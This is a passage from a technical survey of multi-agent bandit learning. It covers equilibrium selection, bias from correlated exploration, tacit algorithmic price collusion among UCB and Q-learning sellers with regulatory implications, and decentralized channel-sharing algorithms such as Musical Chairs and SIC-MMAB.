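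The guarantee can't extend to all starting points, because a game may have several equilibria or loops that attract the learners. An unlucky series of rewards may also push learners away from one of these permanently, however close to it they start.

Their algorithm adds up the gradient steps and plays the valid probabilities closest to the total, so unlike a softmax gradient bandit, it can give an action a probability of exactly zero. They leave the softmax version as an open question. When agents see only their rewards, the algorithm also needs a separate exploration rate, because the noise in its gradient estimates would otherwise grow without limit as probabilities approach zero. That rate and the learning rate must fall on related schedules, so this version still needs the scheduled exploration that gradient bandits were supposed to replace. For one class of equilibria that includes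 the strict ones, the expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks like 1/√n after n updates if the learning rate is proportional to 1/n, with a large enough constant, and the exploration rate is proportional to 1/√n.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

The Stag Hunt has two strict equilibria, and one is better for both agents. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
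|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 1 + 3q on average and hunting hare always earns 3, so stag is better only if q is above 2/3. Two gradient bandits that start out equally likely to hunt either one therefore drift towards hare, as the players in the three-arm trap drift towards the block.

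Steady exploration doesn't fix this. Garrido-Merchán calculated the long-run behavior of a rule in which agents take turns choosing actions, using a softmax over their payoffs against the other agent's current action. With a lot of randomness, both hunted stag 26% of the time and both hunted hare 43%. With very little randomness, both hunted hare 99.995% of the time. Hunting hare is safer if the other agent may make a mistake, so random choices move the pair out of mutual stag hunting more easily than out of mutual hare hunting.

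Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study how to make learners more likely to reach the better equilibrium. Their approach is to get the learners into the region from which Giannou and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence. Each learner adds a correction for how its current policy will change the other agents' next updates. In a Stag Hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of 441 starting points, and the corrected version from 42.6%. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the correction raised the rate of cooperative outcomes from 8% to between 32% and 37%. Correcting only for the effect on the agent's own future learning left the rate at 8%.

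The proof assumes that the correction points in a helpful direction near the desired equilibrium. The correction doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, so leaving it on shifts the point where learning stops. The researchers therefore recommend phasing it out once the agents are close, although this hardly changed the Stag Hunt result (42.5% against 41.25%). Their first tests with neural networks were noisier. An independent learner can't compute the correction from its own actions and rewards alone, because it has to know or estimate how the others learn.

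### When one agent's exploration leaks to another

So far, each agent has drawn its random choices independently. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) examines what happens if one agent can partly observe another's exploration before it acts. The paper studies continuous actions, such as how much of a resource to use, and a different gradient estimator from the one in this section. The learner adds a small random change to its action and multiplies the resulting cost by the direction of that change to estimate the slope, without using softmax or preferences.

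The method works because other agents' random changes normally average out. Suppose that player 1's action is a single number x₁, which it changes by δ or −δ at random. Player 2 detects the direction and changes its own action x₂ by c times as much. Instead of the slope of its payoff u₁ in its own action, player 1 then estimates

∂u₁/∂x₁ + c · ∂u₁/∂x₂

The second term does not shrink with δ. A noisy signal also produces this term, and if player 2 receives the signal only half the time, the bias is half as large.

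For example, suppose two firms choose outputs x₁ and x₂, and each earns its own output times (1 − x₁ − x₂). In equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. Now suppose that whenever firm 1 tries a higher or lower output, firm 2 changes its own output in the same direction by half as much (c = 0.5). Expansion then looks worse to firm 1 than it is, so firm 1 settles at 0.25 and firm 2 at 0.375. Ignoring the small losses from exploration, firm 2 earns 0.141 and firm 1 earns 0.094.

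Tang and colleagues proved that play converges close to such a shifted equilibrium in two-player games that satisfy a strong form of stability, if the coupling isn't too strong. Firm 1's payoff measurements are all correct, so checking them would not expose the deception. Tang and colleagues suggest defenses that aim to remove the correlation, such as masking the exploration with extra noise or acting at different times. UCB learners can explore in correlated ways without any leak, because two similar learners may explore in the same rounds.

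## Prisoner's Dilemmas and price competition: how the exploration rule changes the outcome

Many online sellers leave their prices to software that tries different ones and keeps those that earn the most. Each price is then an arm, and its profit depends on what rivals charge at the same time. Suppose two firms each choose between a high and a low price and earn these profits, with the row firm's first:

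| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Charge low** | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because the low price earns 0.4 more if the rival charges high and 0.3 more if the rival charges low, so mutual low prices are the only equilibrium of a single round. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied how standard bandit learners behave in such games when each receives only its own price and profit as input. They call a run collusive if, from some round on, the high price ranks above the low one in both firms' records. The term does not imply an agreement, since neither learner is told that it has a rival.

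### Two UCB learners that move in step

Suppose both firms use UCB1 and break ties in favor of the high price. Both charge the high price in round 1 and earn 0.6, then both try the low price in round 2 and earn 0.3. Because UCB1 is deterministic and the firms have identical records, they keep making identical choices. The sequence begins high, low, high, low, high, high, low. Each firm returns to the low price when that price's exploration bonus has grown enough, but its rival does so in the same round, so the low price always earns 0.3 and neither firm observes that undercutting would earn 1.

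The average payoff stays at 0.6 for the high price and 0.3 for the low price. By the formula of Han and colleagues, each firm charges the low price in about 22 of the first 100 rounds and 156 of the first 10,000. Each earns about 5,950 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 3,000 if both always charged the low price.

In this result, each firm has positive external regret but negative policy regret. With the rival's actual prices held fixed, charging low throughout would have earned a firm about 9,890, so its external regret is about 3,940 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Policy regret accounts for the rival's reactions. A UCB1 rival would have responded to constant low prices by charging low itself, leaving the firm with only about 3,110. Constant high prices would have earned less than 100 because the rival would have learned to undercut. Each firm therefore earns more than it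 could have earned with any fixed price.

Random tie-breaking doesn't prevent this outcome. If one firm starts with the high price and the other with the low price, and they swap in round 2, both have earned 0 from the high price and 1 from the low price. Their records then match, so they choose the same price in every round from round 3, and the misleading first results gradually count for less in the averages. After five plays of each price, the high price averages 0.48 and the low price 0.44. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, proved for UCB1 with two prices and noiseless profits that the firms always choose the same price from the third round on and that the share of low prices tends to zero.

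Douglas and colleagues extended the result to any deterministic bandit rule that tries every action and depends only on each action's average payoff and play count, provided both firms use the same version. For UCB with random or unequal tie-breaking, they require only that the exploration bonus of an action played once exceed the profit a firm earns when both set low prices.

### Synchronicity

Now suppose the rival charges high with probability q, independently of the firm's own choice in that round. The high price then earns 0.6q on average and the low price earns q + 0.3(1 − q), which is more by

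0.3 + 0.1q.

The low price therefore looks better whatever q is. For the high price to look better, the firms' choices must be correlated. Douglas and colleagues measure this with two numbers per firm, which they call synchronicity. Let s_H be the share of the firm's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged high, and s_L the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also charged low. The high price has averaged 0.6·s_H and the low price 1 − 0.7·s_L, so the high price looks better if

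0.6·s_H + 0.7·s_L > 1.

If the two learners always choose the same price, s_H = s_L = 1 and the left side is 1.3. If they choose independently, s_H = q and s_L = 1 − q, and the left side is at most 0.7. Douglas and colleagues proved that when the two firms' choices have zero or negative covariance, the low price looks better in every Prisoner's Dilemma of this form.

Which price looks better to a firm depends on which prices matched, as well as how often they matched. Suppose two firms have both charged high in ten rounds and have undercut each other once each. The high price has earned each firm an average payoff of 0.55, and the low price has earned 1. If they have instead both charged high in five rounds and both charged low in five, with the same two undercuts, the averages are 0.50 and 0.42. Prices matched in ten of twelve rounds in both cases, but the high price looks better only in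 the second. A firm overrates the high price only if its rival has also charged low in most of the rounds in which the firm charged low.

### Constant, front-loaded and fading exploration

Epsilon-greedy learners with a constant exploration rate draw their random choices independently, which eventually breaks any correlation between their prices. If ε = 0.1 and both firms favor the high price, each faces a high price from its rival in 95% of rounds, whichever price it charges. Its average payoff therefore approaches 0.57 for the high price and 0.965 for the low price, so one firm eventually switches. If both favor the low price, the averages approach 0.03 for the high price and 0.335 for the low price, and neither firm has reason to switch. Douglas and colleagues proved that two such learners never collude in the long run, for any constant rates above zero.

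Reaching the long-run outcome can take many rounds. Suppose that ε is 0.01, both firms now favor the high price, and the first 100 times one firm charged the low price, its rival did too. That firm now tries the low price about once in 200 rounds and usually earns 1. It needs 75 such trials, or about 15,000 rounds, before its average payoff from the low price exceeds its average from the high price.

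The proof extends to any pair of rules that never let a probability fall below some floor, as long as both firms' probabilities converge. Douglas and colleagues show why convergence is needed with an example in which two firms both charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. The firms choose independently in each round, but because their probabilities rise and fall together, their prices are correlated over the whole run. If mutual high prices earn 0.9 and mutual low prices earn 0.1, the high price earns 0.74 on average and the low price 0.57.

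Explore-then-commit is the rule behind an ordinary A/B test. The learner chooses prices at random for a set number of rounds, then keeps the one with the better average. If both firms explore for a single round, they collude in the quarter of runs where both happen to charge the high price. The probability of collusion falls exponentially as exploration gets longer. With the profits above, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues gives roughly 24% after 10 rounds, 6% after 20 and less than 0.1% after 50. But if both firms start with the same price and alternate between the two instead of drawing at random, they again charge the same price in every round and collude.

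For epsilon-greedy with a fading rate, more exploration does not have the same effect. Douglas and colleagues examined geometric decay, where the exploration rate in round t is βᵗ, rather than the 1/t schedule. At first both firms choose almost at random, so both come to favor the low price. While they do, each charges high with probability βᵗ/2, and both charge high with probability β²ᵗ/4. Adding these up over all rounds gives about 1/(2(1 − β)) high-price rounds per firm, of which about 1/(4(1 − β²)) meet another high price. Synchronicity for the high price is the ratio of the two,

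s_H ≈ 1 / (2(1 + β)),

which is close to 1/4 when β is close to 1. The average for the high price therefore ends up near 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Meanwhile the firms charge low together more and more often, so the average for the low price sinks towards the profit from mutual low prices. With a profit of 0.3 it stays above 0.15, and the firms keep competing. With a profit of 0.1 it would fall below 0.15, and the high price would look better to both.

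This gives the rule of thumb that collusion is likely if mutual low prices earn less than a quarter of what mutual high prices earn. The rule matched simulations of 10,000 rounds well, and the boundary was sharper when decay was slower. Early competition thus makes later collusion possible, because both firms learn from it that low prices earn little.

### Unequal bonuses and staggered starts

Two firms are unlikely to run identical UCB rules and start them at the same moment. Douglas and colleagues relaxed these two assumptions one at a time, with randomly drawn profits and 10,000 rounds per run. When the firms had bonuses of different widths, 41.3% of 73,000 runs ended in collusion. When the bonuses were equal but one firm started between 1 and 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 runs did. The length of the head start made little difference, with collusion in 38.6% of runs when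 it was less than 20 rounds and 36.0% when it was 80 or more.

These percentages describe the mix of games the researchers drew, not the odds for any particular market. Without noise, each combination of profits and bonuses has a single outcome, but small changes in either can reverse it, and the simulations showed no simple pattern. Collusion is guaranteed only when the learners are identical. When they differ, it is still common but very hard to predict.

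### Noise and correlated price experiments

Real profits fluctuate for reasons other than prices. Hansen and colleagues studied the effect of such noise in a market where each firm sells

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

and has no costs. The equilibrium price is 0.40, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 0.80. Each firm chose among 91 prices with UCB1-Tuned, modified to drop prices that were clearly inferior, and saw its profit plus a random error. The table gives the median price at the end of 2 million rounds, over 500 simulations:

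| Largest possible error | ±10 | ±2.5 | ±1 | ±0.4 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both use UCB1-Tuned** | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| **Both use epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01** | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| **One uses UCB1-Tuned, the other copies its price** | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Noise gives the two UCB learners different records, so they stop testing the same prices at the same time. Their final prices were within one cent of each other in 3% of simulations with the most noise and 69% with the least. But the noise has to be large to have this effect. An error of up to ±1 is several times each firm's profit, which is only 0.144 at the equilibrium price and 0.192 at the monopoly price. The median price was still 0.64.

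The demand formula shows why correlated experiments raise prices. If the rival stays at 0.40, a firm charging p sells 0.72 − 0.9p, and its profit is highest at p = 0.40. If the rival's price always moves with its own, the firm sells 0.48 − 0.3p, and its profit is highest at p = 0.80. The firm does not know the rival's price, so it attributes the whole change in sales to its own. It concludes that a higher price drives away only a third as many customers as it would if the rival's price stayed fixed.

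Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, turned this argument into a convergence proof. Their sellers don't use UCB or any other index. Each seller repeats these steps:

1. Keep a central price, and over a batch of periods charge slightly more or less than that.
2. Fit a straight line to the quantities sold at these prices.
3. Compute the price that would earn the most if the line were correct.
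4. Move the central price part of the way there, then start a new batch.

Over time the batches grow longer and the price changes smaller. If sellers see only their own prices and sales, as in a bandit problem, the long-run outcome depends on how closely their price changes move together. For each seller and rival, let A be the covariance of their price changes divided by the variance of the seller's own changes. For example, if the rival tests its higher price in 75% of the periods in which the seller does so, and in 25% of the others, A is 0.5. Prices converge to the point where each seller would be doing the best it can if raising its own price by one cent raised its rival's by A cents. Sellers don't believe that their prices have this effect, but their biased estimates lead them to act as if they did.

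In the market of Hansen and colleagues, this long-run price is

0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6A).

Independent experiments (A = 0) lead to the equilibrium price of 0.40, and A = 0.5 leads to 0.53. The formula gives the monopoly price of 0.80 at A = 1, but in this market Light and Wang's condition for convergence holds only if A is below 2/3. Under their conditions, the average squared distance from the long-run price shrinks like T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

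A seller that sees its rivals' prices can remove the bias by including them in the fitted line. If every seller does this for every rival, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium even if the experiments are correlated. But Light and Wang describe a market in which small sellers track one large seller and not each other. After accounting for the large seller's price, the other small sellers' prices may tend to move in the opposite direction to a small seller's own, and prices can then settle below the Nash level.

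### Learners that estimate what the other price would have earned

UCB estimates the low price's value only from the rounds in which it charged that price, whereas a mean-based learner compares what each price would have earned in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the low price would have earned 0.3 or 0.4 more than the high price in every round, however closely the firms' choices match, so a mean-based learner must end up charging the low price.

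Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, proved a more general version of this. If all players are mean-based, the share of rounds in which everyone plays an action that survives repeated elimination tends to 1. Each step of the elimination deletes every action that does worse than some alternative, whichever of their remaining actions the other players choose. In the market of Hansen and colleagues, a firm's best reply to a rival's price r is 0.267 + r/3. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, only prices between 0.267 and 0.60 survive. Repeating the step narrows the range to between 0.356 and 0.467, then to between 0.385 and 0.422, and so on towards 0.40. With a finite list of prices, one or two neighboring prices remain. The theorem allows for noisy profits and for sellers that enter at different times.

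The journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also reports tests of algorithms that the theorem does not cover. Two sellers chose among about 20 prices for 250,000 rounds under five models of demand and cost. The algorithms were UCB1-Tuned, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a version of Exp3 with a constant exploration rate. Prices stayed clearly above the Nash level only when both sellers used UCB1-Tuned, and even then they varied widely from run to run. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices ended close to the Nash level, or slightly above it for UCB1-Tuned against epsilon-greedy. The effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers.

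These findings mostly agree with those of Douglas and colleagues about which learners are at risk of colluding. Both groups found high prices when UCB plays itself and competitive prices when both firms use epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate. They differ in emphasis, with Bichler and colleagues calling the risk of collusion "often overstated" because it needs special conditions, and Douglas and colleagues pointing out that shared software could create those conditions.

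Exp3 is the closest relative of a gradient bandit in these tests, and the gradient bandit's update also favors the low price. Two gradient bandits draw their prices independently in each round, given their current preferences. If p is a firm's own probability of charging high and q its rival's, the firm's preference for the low price over the high price grows on average by

2ηp(1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1q)

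per round, which is always positive. The firms' earlier prices may be correlated, but the learner keeps no averages through which old coincidences could mislead it. With η = 0.05 and ignoring noise, the probability of the high price falls from one half to 1% in about 3,600 rounds.

A high learning rate can still produce long spells of high prices. With η = 10, both firms charge the high price in the first round in a quarter of runs, and each then chooses it with probability 0.9975. In about two-fifths of those runs, neither firm tries the low price again within 10,000 rounds. The same chance outcome affects explore-then-commit with a single round of exploration.

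### Why some epsilon-greedy learners do cooperate

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two epsilon-greedy learners with a constant exploration rate may charge high prices most of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems to contradict the proof by Douglas and colleagues that such learners always end up competing. The difference probably lies in how the learners update their estimates. Douglas and colleagues' learners take plain averages, whereas those of Banchio and Mantegazza use Q-learning. After playing action a and receiving a reward r, a Q-learner sets

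Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r + γ · (highest current Q) − Q(a)]

and leaves its other estimates alone. The step size α is constant, and γ is the weight on future rewards. With γ = 0, this is the constant-step average that helps a learner keep up with drifting rewards.

Suppose that α = 0.1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, and that both firms have been charging the high price, which each values at about 0.6. Now and then a firm tries the low price and earns 1, so its estimate for the low price rises. If that estimate started at 0.3, it passes 0.6 after six trials, which take about 1,200 rounds. The firm then switches to the low price, and its rival, now earning nothing, soon follows.

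Now both earn 0.3 in almost every round, and their estimates for the low price fall fast. An estimate of 0.7 drops below 0.6 after three rounds. The estimate for the high price still reflects the time when both firms charged it, because a firm that favors the low price tries the high one only about once in 200 rounds. The high price soon looks better again, so both firms return to it and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two firms' estimates "spontaneous coupling".

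A plain average would fall more slowly. If the low price has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 plays, it takes more than 300 rounds at 0.3 to bring the average below 0.6. The plain average also gives every profitable undercut the same permanent weight, so evidence for the low price accumulates instead of fading after each price war. The forgetting that helps a single learner follow a changing environment therefore also lets two learners repeat the same mistake.

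Banchio and Mantegazza attribute these cycles to the unequal speeds at which a learner updates its two estimates. They proved that if every estimate changes at the same speed, learners avoid the cycles and learn to play only undominated actions, here the low price. One way to equalize the speeds is to tell the learner what its other actions would have earned. Exp3's correction for rarely played actions has a similar effect but uses only the rewards the learner receives.

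### When firms choose their algorithms

The studies so far assign an algorithm to each firm. A firm that expected its rival to adapt might choose a different one. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) let two firms choose how to learn, and treated that choice as a game of its own. Each firm picked a type of policy that had already learned prices against a training partner, and decided how fast to keep updating it. The firms then competed for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The paper measured collusion on a scale from 0% (profits at the one-round Nash equilibrium) to 100% (monopoly profits).

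With equal costs of 1, Q-learning had an equilibrium at about 70% on this scale. Both firms chose policies that had colluded in training but could be exploited, and they protected themselves by adapting quickly. In another equilibrium, firms randomized among several types and reached about 50%. In both equilibria, neither firm could gain by switching to another type on the list, so collusion did not depend on firms choosing badly.

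Collusion depended on the firms having similar costs. When one firm's cost fell to 0.8, that firm preferred policies that had colluded little in training, and collusion did not persist. An earlier study of Q-learning reported 76% collusion with even more unequal costs, but it gave both firms the same settings rather than letting them choose.

UCB policies colluded more than Q-learning policies overall, but they were easier to exploit. When the researchers added an untrained Q-learner to the policies firms could choose, it became part of the equilibrium. This suggests that firms might not stay with UCB if they could choose freely. But the UCB rule in this study sets its price based on both firms' previous prices, so it can learn to react to a rival, which ordinary UCB1 cannot do. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about learners that collude only because their price changes are synchronized.

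Luo and colleagues also prevented the two firms from drawing the same policy or two policies that had trained together. When they paired Q-learning policies that had trained together, collusion could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. Such a pairing may be more realistic for firms that buy their software from the same supplier.

### From simulations to real markets

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of correlated experiments in Amazon prices that other researchers had recorded every 25 minutes during parts of 2014 and 2015. They compared the top two sellers of each of 830 products. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0, as in their simulations with much noise, and near 1, as in those with little. Where demand was steadiest, judging by the number of new reviews per day, the top two sellers also charged more relative to other sellers, as the theory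 predicts. But the data don't show which algorithms the sellers used, what their costs were or how much they sold. Two sellers that respond to the same changes in cost would also have correlated prices.

The simulations are also hard to apply because they take so many rounds. At one price change every 15 minutes, the 250,000 rounds of Bichler and colleagues would take about seven years, and the 2 million rounds of Hansen and colleagues would take 57. Demand and competitors would change long before then. Identical UCB learners fall into lockstep within a few rounds, but the proof requires noiseless profits, simultaneous price changes and the same history. Douglas and colleagues also classify each run by the price the firms prefer at the end, so their classification does not measure how much customers overpay before then.

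It is plausible that sellers change prices simultaneously. Light and Wang note that Amazon limits how often software can request price updates, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times. Some pricing services also update many clients on a common schedule, and many pricing tools reset prices at night, when sales are low. These practices can correlate sellers' experiments even if the sellers don't communicate.

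A ban on using rivals' prices would not prevent this kind of collusion, because the learners in most of these studies never see those prices. In Light and Wang's model, a ban could raise prices, since sellers that observe every rival's price can correct for the correlation. Light and Wang's results suggest that regulators should instead check whether competing sellers test prices independently. That would require records of when each seller's software changed its prices and which changes were experiments, because public data show only the resulting prices.

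## Learners that compete for the same channel

Radio devices often have to share a few channels without a central controller. In the standard model, M devices each choose one of K channels in every round. A device that is alone on a channel receives that channel's random reward, such as 1 if its message gets through and 0 if it doesn't. If several devices choose the same channel, their transmissions collide and they all receive 0. The best arrangement puts one device on each of the M best channels, so regret is

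R(T) = T · (sum of the M highest means) − E[total reward of all devices].

Suppose two devices share channel A, with a mean reward of 0.9, and channel B, with a mean reward of 0.1. If one device chooses A with probability q, the other earns 0.9(1 − q) on average from A and 0.1q from B, so B is the better choice when q is above 0.9. Two learners that move in step earn nothing here because they always choose the same channel, whereas learners that moved in step in the pricing games earned high profits.

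Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, distinguish models by what a device observes. Some devices first sense whether a channel is free of outside traffic, so they can tell a collision from a bad channel. Simpler devices, like independent learners, see only their own reward, so they can't tell whether a reward of 0 came from a collision or a bad channel.

### Two UCB learners that keep colliding

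If both devices use UCB1 and break ties in favor of A, they collide on A in round 1 and on B in round 2. Each then has an average of 0 from one play of each channel, so the indices tie, both devices return to A, and they keep alternating together. Over 10,000 rounds they earn nothing, while two devices on separate channels would earn 10,000 in total.

Random tie-breaking solves this problem, because at every tie the devices have an even chance of choosing differently. But the devices can still develop identical records. Suppose one starts with A and the other with B, and they swap in round 2. With probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, each has now received 1 from A and 0 from B. Both therefore prefer A, so they collide there in rounds 3 and 4, on B in round 5 and on A again in round 6. Every collision adds the same 0 to both records, so they stay identical.

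The learners could separate only if two channels' indices tied again, and this doesn't happen. *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) proves that with rewards of 0 or 1, the UCB1 indices of two channels can't be equal if the channels have given different numbers of 1s. Equality would make ln t the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients, which it never is for a whole number t above 1. A computer's rounding could in principle produce a tie, but in practice the collisions continue.

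The devices start in different orders half of the time, so they lock together with a probability of at least 0.33, and expected regret grows linearly. Besson and Kaufmann found such paths with a program that listed every possible sequence of early rounds. They report 325 failures in 1,000 simulated runs, close to the calculated 0.328. (They list a third channel beside this figure, but their formula covers only two.)

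In *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits Without Collision Sensing*, Trinh and Combes (2021) proposed a simple remedy in which each device adds to every index a normally distributed random number divided by t. By round 10,000 this noise is only about 0.0001, so it matters only when two indices are almost equal. The devices then sometimes choose differently, and their records diverge. With the two channels above and KL-UCB indices, almost 200 of 500 runs had linear regret without the noise, but no run's regret exceeded 1,000 over 10,000 rounds once it was added. Trinh and Combes could not prove a regret bound for several devices, although a single device using this rule still attains the Lai–Robbins bound.

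Gradient bandits choose their channels randomly and independently, so two devices with identical preferences don't always collide. On average, both first move towards A, because A is better until the other device chooses it 90% of the time. If both chose A that often, each would earn only 0.09 per round. But this balance is unstable, because if one device chooses A slightly less often, A becomes more attractive to the other. With η = 0.1, a small difference between their probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 600 rounds under the average update, which drives the devices towards separate channels.

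### Good averages and rare failures

Besson and Kaufmann call a UCB learner "selfish" if it ignores the other devices and computes an ordinary index from its own rewards, including the zeros from collisions. Collisions lower a channel's index, so devices tend to leave crowded channels. In a test with six devices and nine channels, selfish KL-UCB had a clearly lower average regret than RhoRand, a coordinated algorithm that senses the channels and knows the number of devices.

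With two devices, three channels with means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 5,000 rounds, selfish KL-UCB's regret was at least 5,000 in 17 of 1,000 runs. With three devices, this happened in 11 runs. In the two-device test, the regret of the three coordinated algorithms always stayed below 100. The 17 runs add at least 85 to selfish KL-UCB's average regret, but an average over 50 runs could easily include no such failures.

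Besson and Kaufmann conjecture that such failures become rarer with more devices and channels, but selfish learning can still be unreliable in large networks. With nine devices on nine channels, selfish KL-UCB had large regret even on average, while two coordinated algorithms had constant regret.

### Musical Chairs

The algorithm that Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, named Musical Chairs first has every device choose channels at random for a set number of rounds. From its rewards and collisions, each device estimates the channels' means and the number of devices, M. It then does the following:

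1. Pick one of the M best channels at random.
2. If no other device is on it, stay there for the rest of the run, even if others collide with it later.
3. Otherwise, pick again in the next round.

At least one of the M channels is always free of other devices, so each pick succeeds with a probability of at least 1/M. With six devices, the chance that any device still lacks a channel after 50 rounds is below 0.1%. If the estimates are right, regret stops growing once every device has a channel.

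The devices must be able to observe collisions, and they need a lower bound on the gap between the worst channel they should use and the best one they shouldn't. This gap sets the length of the random phase, as it does in the 1/t schedule for epsilon-greedy. When Besson and Kaufmann gave Musical Chairs the true gap in a test with three devices and nine channels, it still did much worse than their own algorithms. One of these, MCTopM, combines KL-UCB with Musical Chairs. A device keeps its channel as long as that channel's index is among its M highest, where M is the number of devices. MCTopM has logarithmic regret and doesn't require the gap as an input, but it does require M and the ability to sense the channels.

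A device that can't observe collisions can treat any reward above 0 as proof that it is alone on the channel. However, *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that a very poor channel may give even a lone device only zeros, so this version needs a lower bound on the mean of the M-th best channel.

### Messages sent by collision

In SIC-MMAB, devices communicate by colliding. They first spread out by Musical Chairs and count one another through a planned series of collisions. They then alternate between an exploration phase, in which they rotate through the channels without colliding, and a communication phase, in which each device reports its rewards to every other device in binary. A device sends a 1 by colliding with the receiver and a 0 by staying on its own channel. Because all devices then have the same data, they can agree on which channels to drop and which device gets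 each good one.

Boursier and Perchet proved that the regret from exploration matches, up to a constant factor, what a central controller could achieve. This disproved Besson and Kaufmann's lower bound, under which regret is M times higher without a controller. Besson and Kaufmann's proof had overlooked that collisions can carry information.

The messages take many rounds when there are many devices. For six devices and nine channels, the first exploration phase takes 18 rounds and the messages after it take 540. If no channel drops out earlier, the ninth phase is the first in which exploration takes longer than communication, and it starts after more than 16,000 rounds.

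All devices must also run the same program, start in the same round, know the length of the run and observe collisions. Boursier and Perchet consider the common start unrealistic and offer a second algorithm, DYN-MMAB, for devices that join at different times and see only their own rewards. A device tries channels at random until it identifies the best free one. It treats a channel as occupied after enough zero rewards in a row, which means at least 100 for a mean reward of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds. Regret is still logarithmic, but it grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap among the best channels, and no device may leave.

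*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) allows devices to leave as well as join at unknown times, but again assumes that they observe collisions. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) removes that assumption and lets channel quality change arbitrarily, as long as the changes are fixed in advance. It requires a fixed number of devices and more channels than devices.

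### Epsilon-greedy, Exp3, UCB and Thompson sampling in Wi-Fi

In real networks, interference usually slows a transmission instead of destroying it. *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues, 2017) simulated four neighboring Wi-Fi networks in a symmetric grid. Each network chose among 12 combinations of channel and transmission power, and its reward was its data rate divided by the rate it would have had without interference. The exploration rate of epsilon-greedy and the learning rate of Exp3 both fell as 1/√t.

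Over 10,000 rounds, all four algorithms came close to the average data rate of the proportionally fair arrangement, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the networks' rates and gives 441 megabits per second in total. They differed more in how steady the rates were. With three channels for four networks, two networks must always share, and either can gain by moving to another channel, where it interferes with another network. Epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and UCB kept switching among many actions, while Thompson sampling mostly settled on one action per network and produced the steadiest rates.

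Letting the networks change their settings one at a time made the other three algorithms much steadier but slightly lowered the average data rate. Each network could then measure an action over several rounds while its surroundings changed only gradually. But taking turns requires the networks to agree on an order, which independent learners can't do.

### Why a small constant rate beat decay

A phone or laptop normally connects to the Wi-Fi access point with the strongest signal, which can overload one access point while others have room. Carrascosa and Bellalta (2019), in *Decentralized AP selection using Multi-Armed Bandits*, let 64 simulated devices learn which of 16 access points to use. Each device's reward was the share of its required airtime that it received. They also tested a "sticky" version of epsilon-greedy, in which a satisfied device stops exploring and resumes only after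 a set number of unsatisfactory periods.

With the sticky version and a limit of four such periods, a small constant ε did better than either 1/√t or 1/t. Carrascosa and Bellalta attribute this to the start of the run. Under both schedules, every device begins by choosing at random, so early measurements of crowding at each access point are of little use once the others settle. The same problem arises in Claus and Boutilier's game with penalties. With ε = 0.02, about one device in 64 explores in a given period, and it measures the network roughly as it will be in the next period.

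The test doesn't show that decay itself is harmful, because both schedules start at ε = 1 and no schedule that starts low was tested. The 1/√t schedule takes 2,500 periods to fall to 0.02, which is at least 42 hours if devices reconsider every minute or two. The learner also ranks access points by total rather than average reward, which favors those it has used most.

### Newer comparisons

*Decentralized Spatial Reuse in Wi-Fi* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2026) compared epsilon-greedy with regret matching, which shifts towards actions that would have earned a higher reward than the one just played. Two networks chose their transmission power and how much interference to tolerate before transmitting. When the access points were five meters apart, high power was best for each network and for both together, and both algorithms did well. At four meters, both networks would have gained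 from using less power. Epsilon-greedy stayed at the data rate of the default settings, while regret matching averaged above 80 megabits per second.

This is weak evidence against epsilon-greedy itself. Under the listed settings, its exploration rate was 0.1/√t over 200 decisions, which gives each network fewer than three random choices on average. Regret matching also used signal measurements to estimate what the other actions would have earned, and epsilon-greedy lacked these estimates.

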